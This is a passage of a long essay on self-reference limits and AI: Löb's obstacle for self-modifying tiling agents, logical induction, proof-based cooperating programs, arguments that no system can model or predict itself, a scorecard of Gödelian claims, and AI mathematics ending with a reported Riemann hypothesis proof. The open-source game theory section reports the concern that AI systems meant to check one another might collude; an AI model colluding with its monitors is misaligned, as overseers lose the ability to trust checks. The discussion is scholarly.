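The other construction adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. The theory is consistent because its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. People outside the theory can take κ to be as large as they like, so the pattern can continue for as long as they want. But the agent cannot know how large κ is, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent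 to believe an axiom about κ.

The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested two alternatives in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). One is to let the successor think but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some parts of its code from being rewritten. The successor then loses the independence that made it useful. The other lets the successor act, but replaces "provable" with a notion of "assertible" whose logic does not let one assume that every statement either is or is not assertible.

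### Putting things off forever

Letting agents trust their successors indefinitely creates another problem, which Yudkowsky described in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed eventually. Each day the agent can press it or leave it to its successor, but it may do either only if it can prove that the button will be pressed. The agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will also act only on such a proof, so if it trusts tomorrow's agent, it can conclude that waiting is fine. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

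A series of weaker and weaker theories avoids this, because eventually an agent has no equally capable successor that it can trust and has to press the button itself. *Embedded Agency* describes the task as avoiding two failures. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust them without any reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and may put off acting forever.

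### Replacing proof with probability

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem is about a theory in which whatever is proved is certain, and an agent might manage with slightly less certainty about itself.

In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved a result that makes this precise. One can assign probabilities to all the sentences of a language, including sentences about those probabilities, so that the assignment is almost right about itself. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers *a* and *b*, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. Its own probabilities are therefore pinned down to within any margin, but not necessarily exactly, and this imprecision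 is enough to avoid the liar paradox. The result shows that such an assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. As *Embedded Agency* notes, no computable assignment of probabilities can be fully consistent with a theory that contains enough arithmetic. The tiling paper discusses this approach but leaves open how to build an agent on it.

Three years later a MIRI group found a version that a computer can run. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day as it receives more theorems. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader who limits their losses and uses an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits.

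Many good properties follow from this one condition. When run on PA, the algorithm learns to trust that PA has no contradictions with proofs of bounded length. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the algorithm's probability on day *n* that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most *f*(*n*) symbols approaches 1 as *n* increases. Its probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor disproves its own consistency.

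The algorithm also learns to trust its later beliefs. Suppose that each day it considers a new bundle of goods and knows that it will value the bundle again after more thought. On the assumption that it will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents, it now values it at about 70 cents or more. This is a probabilistic counterpart to "if I prove it, then it is true", but it does not make the algorithm accept everything. The algorithm also handles paradoxical sentences, such as a series in which each sentence is true exactly if the algorithm gives it a probability below 80 per cent on a certain day. The probabilities it assigns to these sentences approach 80 per cent.

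These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues could give only poor bounds on how long that is. If somebody replaced all the algorithm's beliefs with nonsense on day 23, the result would still satisfy their definition. An agent that must decide today whether to switch on a successor needs assurance about today's beliefs, which the theorems don't provide. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, and its inventors called it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

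A more speculative proposal concerns programs that estimate quantities from heuristic arguments, which later arguments can overturn. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that such a program might trust itself in the sense that evidence that a good argument exists would persuade it, even before it saw the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such a program. The standard set theory ZFC proves that any finite collection of its own axioms is consistent, so the program might conclude that ZFC as a whole is almost certainly consistent. It would hold that conclusion provisionally, roughly as mathematicians do.

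Demski and colleagues return to the original question and sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance for everything it might observe. The earlier, less capable agent therefore has to choose the policy for its more capable later self. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a major problem because there are vastly more policies than actions.

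### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence and three facts about provability, and it fails if any one of them is missing. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies this to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. Most of these logics include positive introspection, the principle that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. They also assume that knowledge is true or that belief is consistent. Ahrenbach shows that adding self-referential sentences to such a logic produces a contradiction.

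Some logicians avoid this by keeping self-referential sentences out of the language. Ahrenbach objects that people can understand such sentences and that advanced AI systems will too. The proposed logics instead replace positive introspection with the weaker principle that an agent never believes something while also believing that it doesn't know it. Such an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it.

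The change seems to be enough for belief but not for knowledge. Ahrenbach's logics still include the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. These two principles are enough to produce the Knower paradox without positive introspection, so a logic that keeps both still has to restrict self-reference.

The proposal would not help the agents in the tiling paper either. For them, "believing" an action safe means having a proof that it is safe. Any theory that contains enough arithmetic can check its own proofs, so the counterpart of positive introspection holds whether or not the designer wants it.

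### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help programs trust one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can safely cooperate with a copy, but it will defect against a program that differs by a single character.

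A more flexible program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs of up to *k* characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When DupocBot plays against itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, so one might expect both searches to fail.

Both succeed if *k* is large enough. Let *P* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot. It follows from DupocBot's code that if *P* has a proof of at most *k* characters, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true. Without the limit on length, this would say "if *P* is provable, then *P*", and Löb's theorem would imply that *P* is provable. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that for large *k*, *P* has a proof short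 enough for DupocBot to find.

An agent would like to assume that if its successor's actions are provably safe, then they are safe, but whether they are safe does not depend on the agent's proofs. DupocBot's code makes the corresponding conditional true, because finding the proof causes it to cooperate. The same mechanism can also produce bad outcomes. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") sounds more generous, but it defects against itself, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged.

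*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question Critch and others had left open. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because the proof system proves only truths. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument. Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation between such programs as a possible danger, because AI systems meant to check one another might collude. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other.

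### Would real AI resemble the model?

Readers of Yudkowsky's announcement questioned whether research on the obstacle would make AI any safer. One critic pointed out that the Chinese economy is also a powerful system that improves itself, and so is a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions by studying which settings win more games. Nobody, the critic said, would expect a theory of either to be much use for building safe AI. The critic argued that there might be ten billion comparably plausible models of future AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The critic preferred to wait until the shape of advanced AI became clearer, and meanwhile to help thoughtful people into positions of influence.

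Yudkowsky replied that the first attempt at a hard problem only has to provide a definite starting point, so that people can say exactly what it fails to do. For example, the paper's method does not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities, because new evidence can lower a probability, whereas a proof remains valid when one adds axioms. He said he would also be interested in a formal account of an economy that builds another economy while preserving what it ultimately values, and would count as real progress a list of important properties his own model lacked. He rejected the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies the research.

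He had also compared the work to chess. A method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from a working chess program, but somebody who cannot describe that method is confused about the game. The comparison is partly fair, but everyone agrees on the rules of chess, and the critic doubted that the paper had the right rules. Yudkowsky accepted that the analogy might not hold, and that people able to build a safe AI might solve the Löb problem along the way without working on it directly.

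Critics also objected that people often change their minds and habits without proving anything about their future selves. Defenders of the research answered that careful informal reasoning may suffice for a few changes but not for a billion in a row, because even a very small risk at each step makes eventual failure almost certain. That argument does not depend on first-order logic or Löb's theorem, so it also applies to the neural networks that now help build their successors, which developers check by testing rather than proof. It applies to them only to the extent that a bad change goes unnoticed or cannot be reversed.

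## Informal versions: no system can fully model itself

Several arguments reach conclusions like Lucas's without using Gödel's theorem. According to these arguments, a machine, or a brain, cannot think about itself, contain a complete model of itself, explain itself or predict itself. They are usually based on a real limit, but that limit is narrower than the conclusion.

### A machine as its own subject

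Turing (1950) listed things that people said a machine could never do, such as enjoy strawberries and cream, make mistakes or be the subject of its own thought. He replied that nobody can fully answer the last claim without first showing that machines have thoughts about something. But he argued that a machine's operations do have a subject matter, at least for the people who work with it. When a machine is solving *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0, that equation is its subject matter. In the same sense, a machine can be its own subject matter. It can help write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. Turing expected all this in the near future, and some of it has long been routine. For example, a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, can translate its own source code.

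The objection still has some force if "thought" means conscious thought, because processing data about itself does not show that a machine experiences anything. Turing suspected that critics often meant this. But this doubt concerns whether machines think at all, so it applies equally to a machine working on an equation.

### Models that contain themselves

A more common argument is that a machine can model itself, but not completely. *Facing Complexity* (2011) applies this argument to the intelligence imagined by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A complete model of the universe would be part of the universe, so it would have to contain a model of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end.

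A perfectly detailed map lying in the park it depicts would have to include an image of itself. If the park is a kilometre wide and the map a metre wide, that image would be one millimetre wide. It would contain another image a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and so on without end. But real maps leave things out, so the mapmaker can draw the one-millimetre image as a dot and stop there.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied the same idea to minds in 1965. Under his definition in *Matter, Mind and Models*, one thing is a model of another, for a particular person, to the extent that the person can use it to answer the questions they care about. A machine's model of itself can therefore be much simpler than the machine, and the model inside that model can be empty. For example, a delivery robot needs data on its own width, speed and battery level to plan a route, but it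 doesn't need a model of how it plans.

Even a complete self-description can fit inside a machine. The perfect map is a problem because it has to depict each of its parts with a separate, smaller part. A quine avoids this by using one template twice. Minsky pointed out that a machine that prints its entire description can also carry out any other computation, so the description need not use up the whole machine. Descriptions can also be much shorter than the things they describe. The design of a memory chip with a billion identical cells only has to specify one cell and the cells' arrangement. Minsky added that a machine could run its own description step by step to work out what it would do in an imagined situation.

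The regress does rule out a machine that records everything it is doing at each moment, because making the record is one more thing to record. Minsky wrote that such a machine would never get past the first step. Part of a machine's memory also cannot hold a different record for every state of the whole. A memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and any smaller part of it has fewer. But Minsky saw no logical reason why a machine could not understand the principles on which it works or, given enough memory, examine every detail of an earlier state it had recorded.

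### Hayek: explaining as classifying

The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove a similar limit in *The Sensory Order*, a 1952 book on psychology. He regarded explanation as a kind of classification and argued that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects. Since a brain cannot be more complex than itself, he concluded that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

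Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a classifier's complexity by the number of classes it has to tell apart. Suppose objects differ in ten properties, each either present or absent. An object then belongs to at most ten of the corresponding classes, but the classifier needs a different response for each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of properties. Hayek also claimed that no calculating machine can work out how many distinct operations it can perform. For example, a machine that can show numbers only up to 999,999,999 can perform far more distinct additions than that.

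Hayek counted correctly but used different measures for the object and the classifier. Ten switches can produce 1,024 different responses, so a classifier may need no more parts than the objects have properties. The calculator example has a similar flaw. The machine can show the results of exactly 250,000,000,000,000,000 additions of two different numbers, and it could display that count in two halves of nine digits each. Explaining oneself also doesn't require being able to classify every possible thing of one's own kind. A program that prints its own text, for example, has to describe only one program.

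Hayek's argument holds up only as a limit on memory, because no part of a brain can keep a complete record of the state of the whole brain. He conceded that people could understand the general principles on which the brain works, and that a more complex brain might explain ours in detail. He even allowed that people might use those principles to build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do, as they build calculators without knowing the answers in advance. His limit therefore applies to a brain working without such help.

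He also held that nobody can fully explain a single thought, because the character of each mental event depends on its relations to all the others. By that standard, nobody has fully explained any event in a large computer program either, yet programmers find the causes of particular bugs every day.

### Predictions that affect what they predict

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that prediction has limits even in a world without chance. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) explains that he thought of predictors as real machines that measure their surroundings, compute, and print or display the result. These machines are part of the world they predict. In a 1957 preface quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper said he could prove that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results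 by scientific methods.

This is partly right, since a machine that worked out today exactly what it will discover tomorrow would have made the discovery today. But the argument applies only to results that the machine cannot reach any sooner. A program that prints the date every noon can print today what it will print tomorrow. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book on the subject in the London Review of Books under the title *The Open Universe*, found it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future *with certainty*, which leaves room for predictions that are usually right.

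Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, credited Popper with the basic point and applied it to human choice. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagined an observer who knows every detail of your brain and predicts whether you will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. Reading the prediction changes your brain, so it is no longer in the state the prediction was based on. The observer could try to allow for this, but that may change the prediction, which would then have a different effect, and so on indefinitely. MacKay concluded that nobody can offer you an infallible prediction of a voluntary choice, even if your brain is completely deterministic. A sneeze already under way is different, because a prediction will not stop it. He accepted that the observer might predict your breakfast correctly if you never learned of the prediction.

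But allowing for a prediction's effects does not always lead to an endless regress. Suppose that 90,000 people will visit a beach if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast deters one person for every two visitors it predicts. A forecast of 90,000 would bring 45,000 people, a forecast of 45,000 would bring 67,500, and a forecast of 67,500 would bring 56,250. The corrections get smaller and the forecasts approach 60,000, which would come true if published. Similarly, someone who has porridge every day will probably still have it after reading a prediction that they will. The observer needs a prediction that stays correct after the person reads it, and whether one exists depends on how the person reacts.

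### A program that does the opposite

For some reactions there is no such prediction. This Python program takes a prediction of its own output, either 0 or 1, and returns the other number:

```
def contrary(prediction):
    return 1 - prediction
```

Suppose a system takes a prediction of its own output as input, and outputs 1 if the input is 0 and 0 if the input is 1. A correct prediction *p* would have to satisfy *p* = 1 − *p*. The only solution is one half, which is not a possible output. *Foundations of Nonlinear Dynamics or Real Dynamics, Ideal Dynamics, Unpredictable Dynamics* describes a physical version, in which a computer predicts the colour of the next ball from a device that always releases the colour the computer did not predict.

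Yet the program is deterministic, and anyone who reads the code can understand it in a few seconds. An observer who knows that the input will be 0 can correctly predict that the output will be 1, as long as the prediction isn't given to the program. A programmer could also have the program begin by printing its own text and the sentence "the output will be the opposite of the input", which would be a complete self-description and a true self-prediction. The only limit is that the program's input can't be a correct prediction of its output.

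More computing power does not help. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that no intellect inside a universe, even a clockwork one, can reliably predict that universe's future. For any intellect in it, there is some question that the intellect cannot answer correctly. The philosopher Izolda Takács concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself. The contrary program supports this conclusion if determinism means that some predictor inside the world could always announce what will happen. It counts against the conclusion if determinism means only that earlier events fix later ones, because the program's input fixes its output without contradiction.

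Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person can defeat a prediction even if it is never announced. Someone who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option they choose can work out the prediction and do something else, provided they have all the predictor's information and enough time and computing power to draw the same conclusions. Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem. New information may make the person's choice predictable, but only until the person has it too, just as a new axiom settles one Gödel sentence but leaves another undecided.

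This argument applies only to a subject who wants to defy the predictor, knows everything the predictor knows and can calculate quickly enough. Most computer programs are not built to defy forecasts, so researchers have to measure how well a particular AI model predicts its own behaviour.

### Self-models as part of a mind

Minsky thought that an intelligent machine would need a model of itself, because advanced problem-solving depends on planning, and a planner has to represent its own goals and resources. He suggested that people use a model of themselves to answer simple questions, such as how tall they are, and that they need a second model, which describes the first, to say what kind of thing they are.

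He used this to explain why people believe that mind and body are separate. A person's self-model has one part for the body as a physical object and another for goals, feelings and social life. Someone who describes this model will report having both a body and a mind, and will struggle to explain how they are connected. Minsky expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn as people about consciousness and free will. A simplified self-model avoids the regress but can be wrong, so the machines' convictions would be evidence only about their models of themselves.

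The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave self-reference an even larger role in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). According to *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* (2013), a profile by James Somers, he had wondered since he was about 14 how matter could produce a self, and thought he had found the answer in Gödel's proof. Rules for manipulating symbols can produce statements about the system that the rules define. Hofstadter proposed that a self arises similarly, when the brain's symbols come to represent its own activity. He therefore treated Gödel's proof as a clue to how a machine could have a mind, whereas Lucas had used it to argue that no machine could.

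The book also made a forecast about chess, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought programs might one day beat anyone, but they would not be just chess programs. They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, and one might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He offered this as a personal opinion that might change.

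Davis wrote after world champion Garry Kasparov had beaten IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in a match, and he already considered the forecast "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, though it could not answer basic questions such as what checkmate is. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov in 1997. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, some scientists hailed the result as a landmark on the way to human-level AI. Kasparov later compared Deep Blue's intelligence to an alarm clock's, and noted that a $50 home computer program could by then crush most grandmasters.

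Hofstadter had wrongly assumed that only a general mind could play chess better than any human. In *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he dismisses Deep Blue's success, saying "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" and adding that it reveals nothing about how people play.

Hofstadter was also dismissive of early language models. In 2022 he published nonsense questions that OpenAI's GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense, including one about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. He concluded too quickly that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. *Douglas Hofstadter*, a wiki page with excerpts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a reader's demonstration that GPT-3 would point out such nonsense if the user asked it to.

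By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. He said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that he was terrified because he expected AI to eclipse people soon. He would never have thought, he said, that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and the human mind might be less complex than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Signals travel one way while a language model produces each word, but that word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the process as a whole contains a loop.

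## What each argument predicted

Hofstadter's forecast about chess was specific enough to test, and it was wrong. Few of the other arguments came with such a specific forecast. They mostly concern what a machine could do in principle, with unlimited time and memory. Their implications for real computers depend on the premises that people added to the theorems.

Gödel predicted from his own results that "it will never be possible to replace the mathematician by a machine", even for problems about whole numbers. Sieg (2006) quotes this line in *On mind & Turing's machines*, from a manuscript Gödel wrote in the late 1930s. Gödel made a similar claim in a 1939 logic course about deciding whether a formula of predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", is true whatever its symbols stand for. Church and Turing had proved that no machine can decide this for every formula, and Gödel concluded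 that no machine could replace the human mind even for this task. That follows only if people can decide every formula, which nobody has shown.

Nagel and Newman wrote in *Concluding Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, that there are innumerable problems in elementary number theory that machines with fixed built-in directives cannot answer, however ingenious or fast the machines are. Each consistent machine of this kind leaves infinitely many questions unsettled, but it doesn't follow that mathematicians can answer those questions or that research depends on them.

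Turing suspected that most claims about what machines could never do were generalizations from the machines people had already seen. People had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

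### The claims and what would count against them

| Claim | Who is committed to it | Theorem or added premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will lack the insight needed for research mathematics. | Gödel in the 1930s; Nagel and Newman, for machines with fixed rules; Penrose, if research needs the understanding he describes | Added premise: mathematicians have an ability that no program has, and research depends on it | A machine finds the main idea of a proof that experts had looked for and missed |
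| Machines will not grasp Gödelian reasoning. | Lucas and Penrose, but only for a machine's own Gödel sentence; the broad claim is a loose reading of them | Theorem for the narrow claim, if the machine is a consistent formal system; added premise for the broad one | For the broad claim, a machine applies Gödel's proof correctly to an unfamiliar system and sees that the result depends on consistency |
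| A machine cannot take its own performance into account without an added part. | Lucas | Added premise, which conflicts with the recursion theorem | A fixed program reviews its own results and uses them to do better |
| No sound machine can know both its program and its soundness. | Gödel, Benacerraf, Reinhardt | Theorem about an idealised knower | Nothing; any apparent counterexample would fail one of the theorem's conditions |
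| Stable self-modification requires something like proof. | Yudkowsky, for changes that could be catastrophic | Added premises: every change carries a separate risk, and nobody can detect and undo a bad one | A very long series of AI-built successors keeps the original goals with only tests to check them |
| No system can model itself usefully. | A loose reading of Hayek and Popper, who denied only complete explanation and certain prediction | Added premise: a useful model must be complete | A system predicts its own behaviour well enough to plan around it |
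| No single machine can do everything a mind can. | Lucas, Penrose | Added premise: people can know that the proposed machine is consistent | Nothing that Lucas would accept |
| Machines will help to write and revise their own programs. | Turing | Neither; a forecast about engineering that the theorems allow | Machines contribute nothing useful to their own programs despite long effort |

Turing's forecast differs from Gödel's partly because Turing had a different kind of machine in mind. Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, quotes a 1948 report where Turing wrote that an intelligent mind needs both discipline and initiative. A computer that follows its instructions already has discipline. Turing defined initiative as whatever else intelligence requires, and proposed to find out what that is in people and copy it in machines. He expected such machines to learn from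 their surroundings. Engineers can find out whether a program can show initiative by trying to build one that does. Gödel also stressed that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", but he thought its development might follow a method that no machine could carry out.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who cannot solve even the paper's simplified problems must be "very far off" from building a stable self-modifying AI. A participant in the discussion pointed out that this claim was about building an AI whose goals stay safe, and that nobody had said one must solve the Löb problem to build a general AI. An AI that improves its successors is therefore a counterexample only if those successors also keep its goals.

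### What Lucas and Gödel allowed

Lucas conceded in 1961 that people could build a machine to simulate any desired piece of mind-like behaviour, but he argued that no machine could simulate every piece. He compared this to the fact that every number has a greater one, but no number is greater than all the others. On this view, no single achievement by a machine counts against his argument.

Lucas also held that any system that answered the Gödel question correctly was, for that reason alone, not a Turing machine. Turing had compared brains and machines to an atomic pile, in which little happens below a critical size and a chain reaction starts above it. Lucas agreed that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to act on its own account, but said it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". In his view, its makers would have found a new way to create a mind.

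This makes his thesis impossible to refute by experiment, because a machine that fails the question is consistent with the thesis, and anything that passes doesn't count as a machine. This follows partly from Gödel's theorem, since no consistent formal system proves its own Gödel sentence, and partly from how he chose to use the word "machine".

Lucas could not use that decision to reclassify today's language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, as something other than machines. He counted something as a machine if one could understand the whole from its parts, and if what each part did was either determined by its construction and initial state or selected at random from definite alternatives. A language model meets this condition. It often surprises its makers, but anyone with the program, the input and a record of the random choices could recompute every word. Lucas would therefore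 have to call it a machine however well it did mathematics, and its successes would fall under his first concession.

In *The Gödelian Argument*, the text of a 1996 talk, Lucas (2003) repeated that someone might one day create a mind out of silicon. He called his argument a "schema of disproof", to be adapted to each machine that a mechanist proposes. It therefore applies only when somebody claims that a particular machine is equivalent to a particular person's mind. AI developers don't need to claim this, because a program can prove new theorems or write software without matching anybody's mind.

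Gödel, by contrast, described evidence that would count against his own view. In a footnote to his 1951 lecture, quoted in Feferman's *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, he allowed that brain science might one day establish "with empirical certainty" that the brain is a Turing machine and explains all mental phenomena. It might even identify the exact structure that does mathematical thinking. He also allowed that people might find a theorem-proving computer equivalent to mathematical intuition, though they could never prove it reliable. He called this highly unlikely, but for reasons other than the incompleteness theorems, in a remark to Hao Wang quoted in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

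According to Sieg, Gödel thought science might disprove the view that there is no mind separate from matter, perhaps by finding that the brain has too few nerve cells to perform the mind's observable operations. This is a forecast about brains, so progress in AI bears on it only indirectly. Sieg points out that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than the brain. To reach that conclusion, Gödel had to assume that people can solve every whole-number problem of a certain kind, that the brain is a machine with finitely many parts, and that every such machine is equivalent to a Turing machine.

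Feferman calls the possibility of finding such evidence the mechanist's "empirical defense (or escape hatch)". This defense makes mechanism hard to refute too. Even if computers had made no progress in mathematics since 1961, a mechanist could have said that nobody had found the right program. The full thesis also concerns an infinite set of theorems, while researchers can compare only finite samples of what people and machines do.

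### Which formal system is a language model?

Applying Gödel's theorem to a machine requires a list of the sentences the machine asserts. The list is obvious for a program that prints theorems, but a language model has several candidate lists, and it is hard to find one that is consistent and also captures what the model can do.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the standard design every word has some chance of being next, however small. If everything the model could write counts as its theorems, they therefore include both "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Developers often exclude the least likely words, but this does not guarantee consistency. Lucas had allowed machines to choose at random only among steps that could not lead to a contradiction. He thought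 a machine would not give "a convincing parody of intelligent behaviour" to the extent that it worked at random. But a language model's random choices follow probabilities learned from a lot of human writing, so its text can be convincing even though nothing guarantees that each step is valid.

Another candidate includes only the model's most probable answer when someone asks whether a sentence is true. This removes chance, but the answer may still change with the wording of the question, and some answers will be false. If any two answers contradict, the formal system is inconsistent.

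Another option is to keep only the answers that the model would still give after careful checking. Lucas treated people similarly when he counted their contradictions as mistakes. But the list depends on how much checking someone decides is enough. If the model can keep checking forever, there may be no program that prints the final list, as with Rogers's trial-and-error machine.

Tools also make the boundary of the machine unclear. Suppose a model writes proofs and sends them to the proof assistant Lean, which accepts only those that follow its rules. The accepted theorems all belong to Lean's formal system, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But the model can write in plain English that Lean's system is probably consistent, and give reasons, as a mathematician might. If it can also search the web, its assertions depend on what other people have published, so the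 list of its assertions describes the model together with its surroundings.

A formal system also has a fixed language, and Feferman thinks mathematicians don't work under that restriction. He suggests that they follow a finite number of principles, which they extend to new concepts as they meet them. For example, they accept induction for any property, not only for those expressible in the language of Peano arithmetic. He offers this as a revised form of mechanism, which he thinks the Gödelian arguments could not disprove either. Language models also use new definitions introduced in the middle of a conversation.

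Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help him work through the "enormous printout" of a machine's program and find its Gödel sentence. That is reasonable, but it is harder to choose a list of statements and know that it is consistent. He compared his argument to a pair of Oxford examinations. A proposed model of the mind fails the first if the mechanist cannot vouch for its consistency. A language model would fail that examination before Gödel's theorem was applied, and so would most people if everything they had ever said were counted.

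The theorems still apply to language models. If a computer can print a consistent list of a model's assertions, and the list includes enough arithmetic, then the list does not imply its own consistency. But this does not show which research problems the model can solve or how well it can predict its own behaviour.

### Scoring the claims

Each claim should get the score it deserves in the form its holder gave it, concessions included. There are four possible scores:

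- **Refuted:** someone has observed what the claim rules out, or a proof contradicts it. One clear case is enough to refute a claim that something will never happen.
- **Supported:** the claim made a prediction that could easily have failed, and the prediction came true.
- **Untouched:** the evidence does not bear on the claim. This covers theorems, which experiments cannot overturn, and claims that nobody has yet tested properly.
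- **Untestable:** the claim's holders would not accept any possible observation as counting against it.

If a prediction fails, that counts against the premise someone added to the theorem, but the theorem still holds. Part of the philosophical position may also survive. If a machine proved an important new theorem, Penrose could reply that it had done so without understanding, much as Hofstadter said that Deep Blue's chess revealed nothing about how people play. This reply would defend a view about understanding, but not the forecast that machines will be unable to do such research.

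Testing a claim about small risks takes a great deal of evidence. If each modification carried Yudkowsky's one-in-a-thousand risk, twelve in a row would still go well about 99 per cent of the time. A dozen AI-built successors with no visible change in their goals would therefore be almost no evidence against his claim.

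## Evidence from machine mathematics

The claim that machines lack the insight for research mathematics was easy to believe while computers only checked proofs that people had found. For a long time, this was all computers did with Gödel's own theorems. Natarajan Shankar used a theorem-proving program to check the first theorem in 1986, Russell O'Connor checked a version for a wide range of arithmetical systems in 2003, and Lawrence Paulson checked both theorems in 2013. The second theorem is harder to check because the computer must also confirm that the system can carry out the reasoning about its own proofs.

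People supplied nearly all the ideas. They chose which version of the proof to follow, wrote the definitions and broke the argument into many small lemmas. The software filled in routine steps and rejected mistakes. Sieg and Clinton Field went a little further in 2005 with a program that searched for the proofs itself. They gave it the diagonal construction and the basic facts about provability as starting points, so it had to find only the last part of the argument.

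Computers could follow Gödel's reasoning long ago, which Lucas and Penrose never denied. Their broader view of mathematical insight was not seriously tested until AI systems began to settle problems that experts had failed to solve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs where it equals zero), which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, except some well-understood ones, lie on one particular line.

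In the summer of 2026, a staff member at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The best earlier result was 41.6 per cent. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

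Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude produced the full proof on 20 November. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in each digit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note on how they found the proof. The note's timeline of advances spans about six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

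Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different techniques that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

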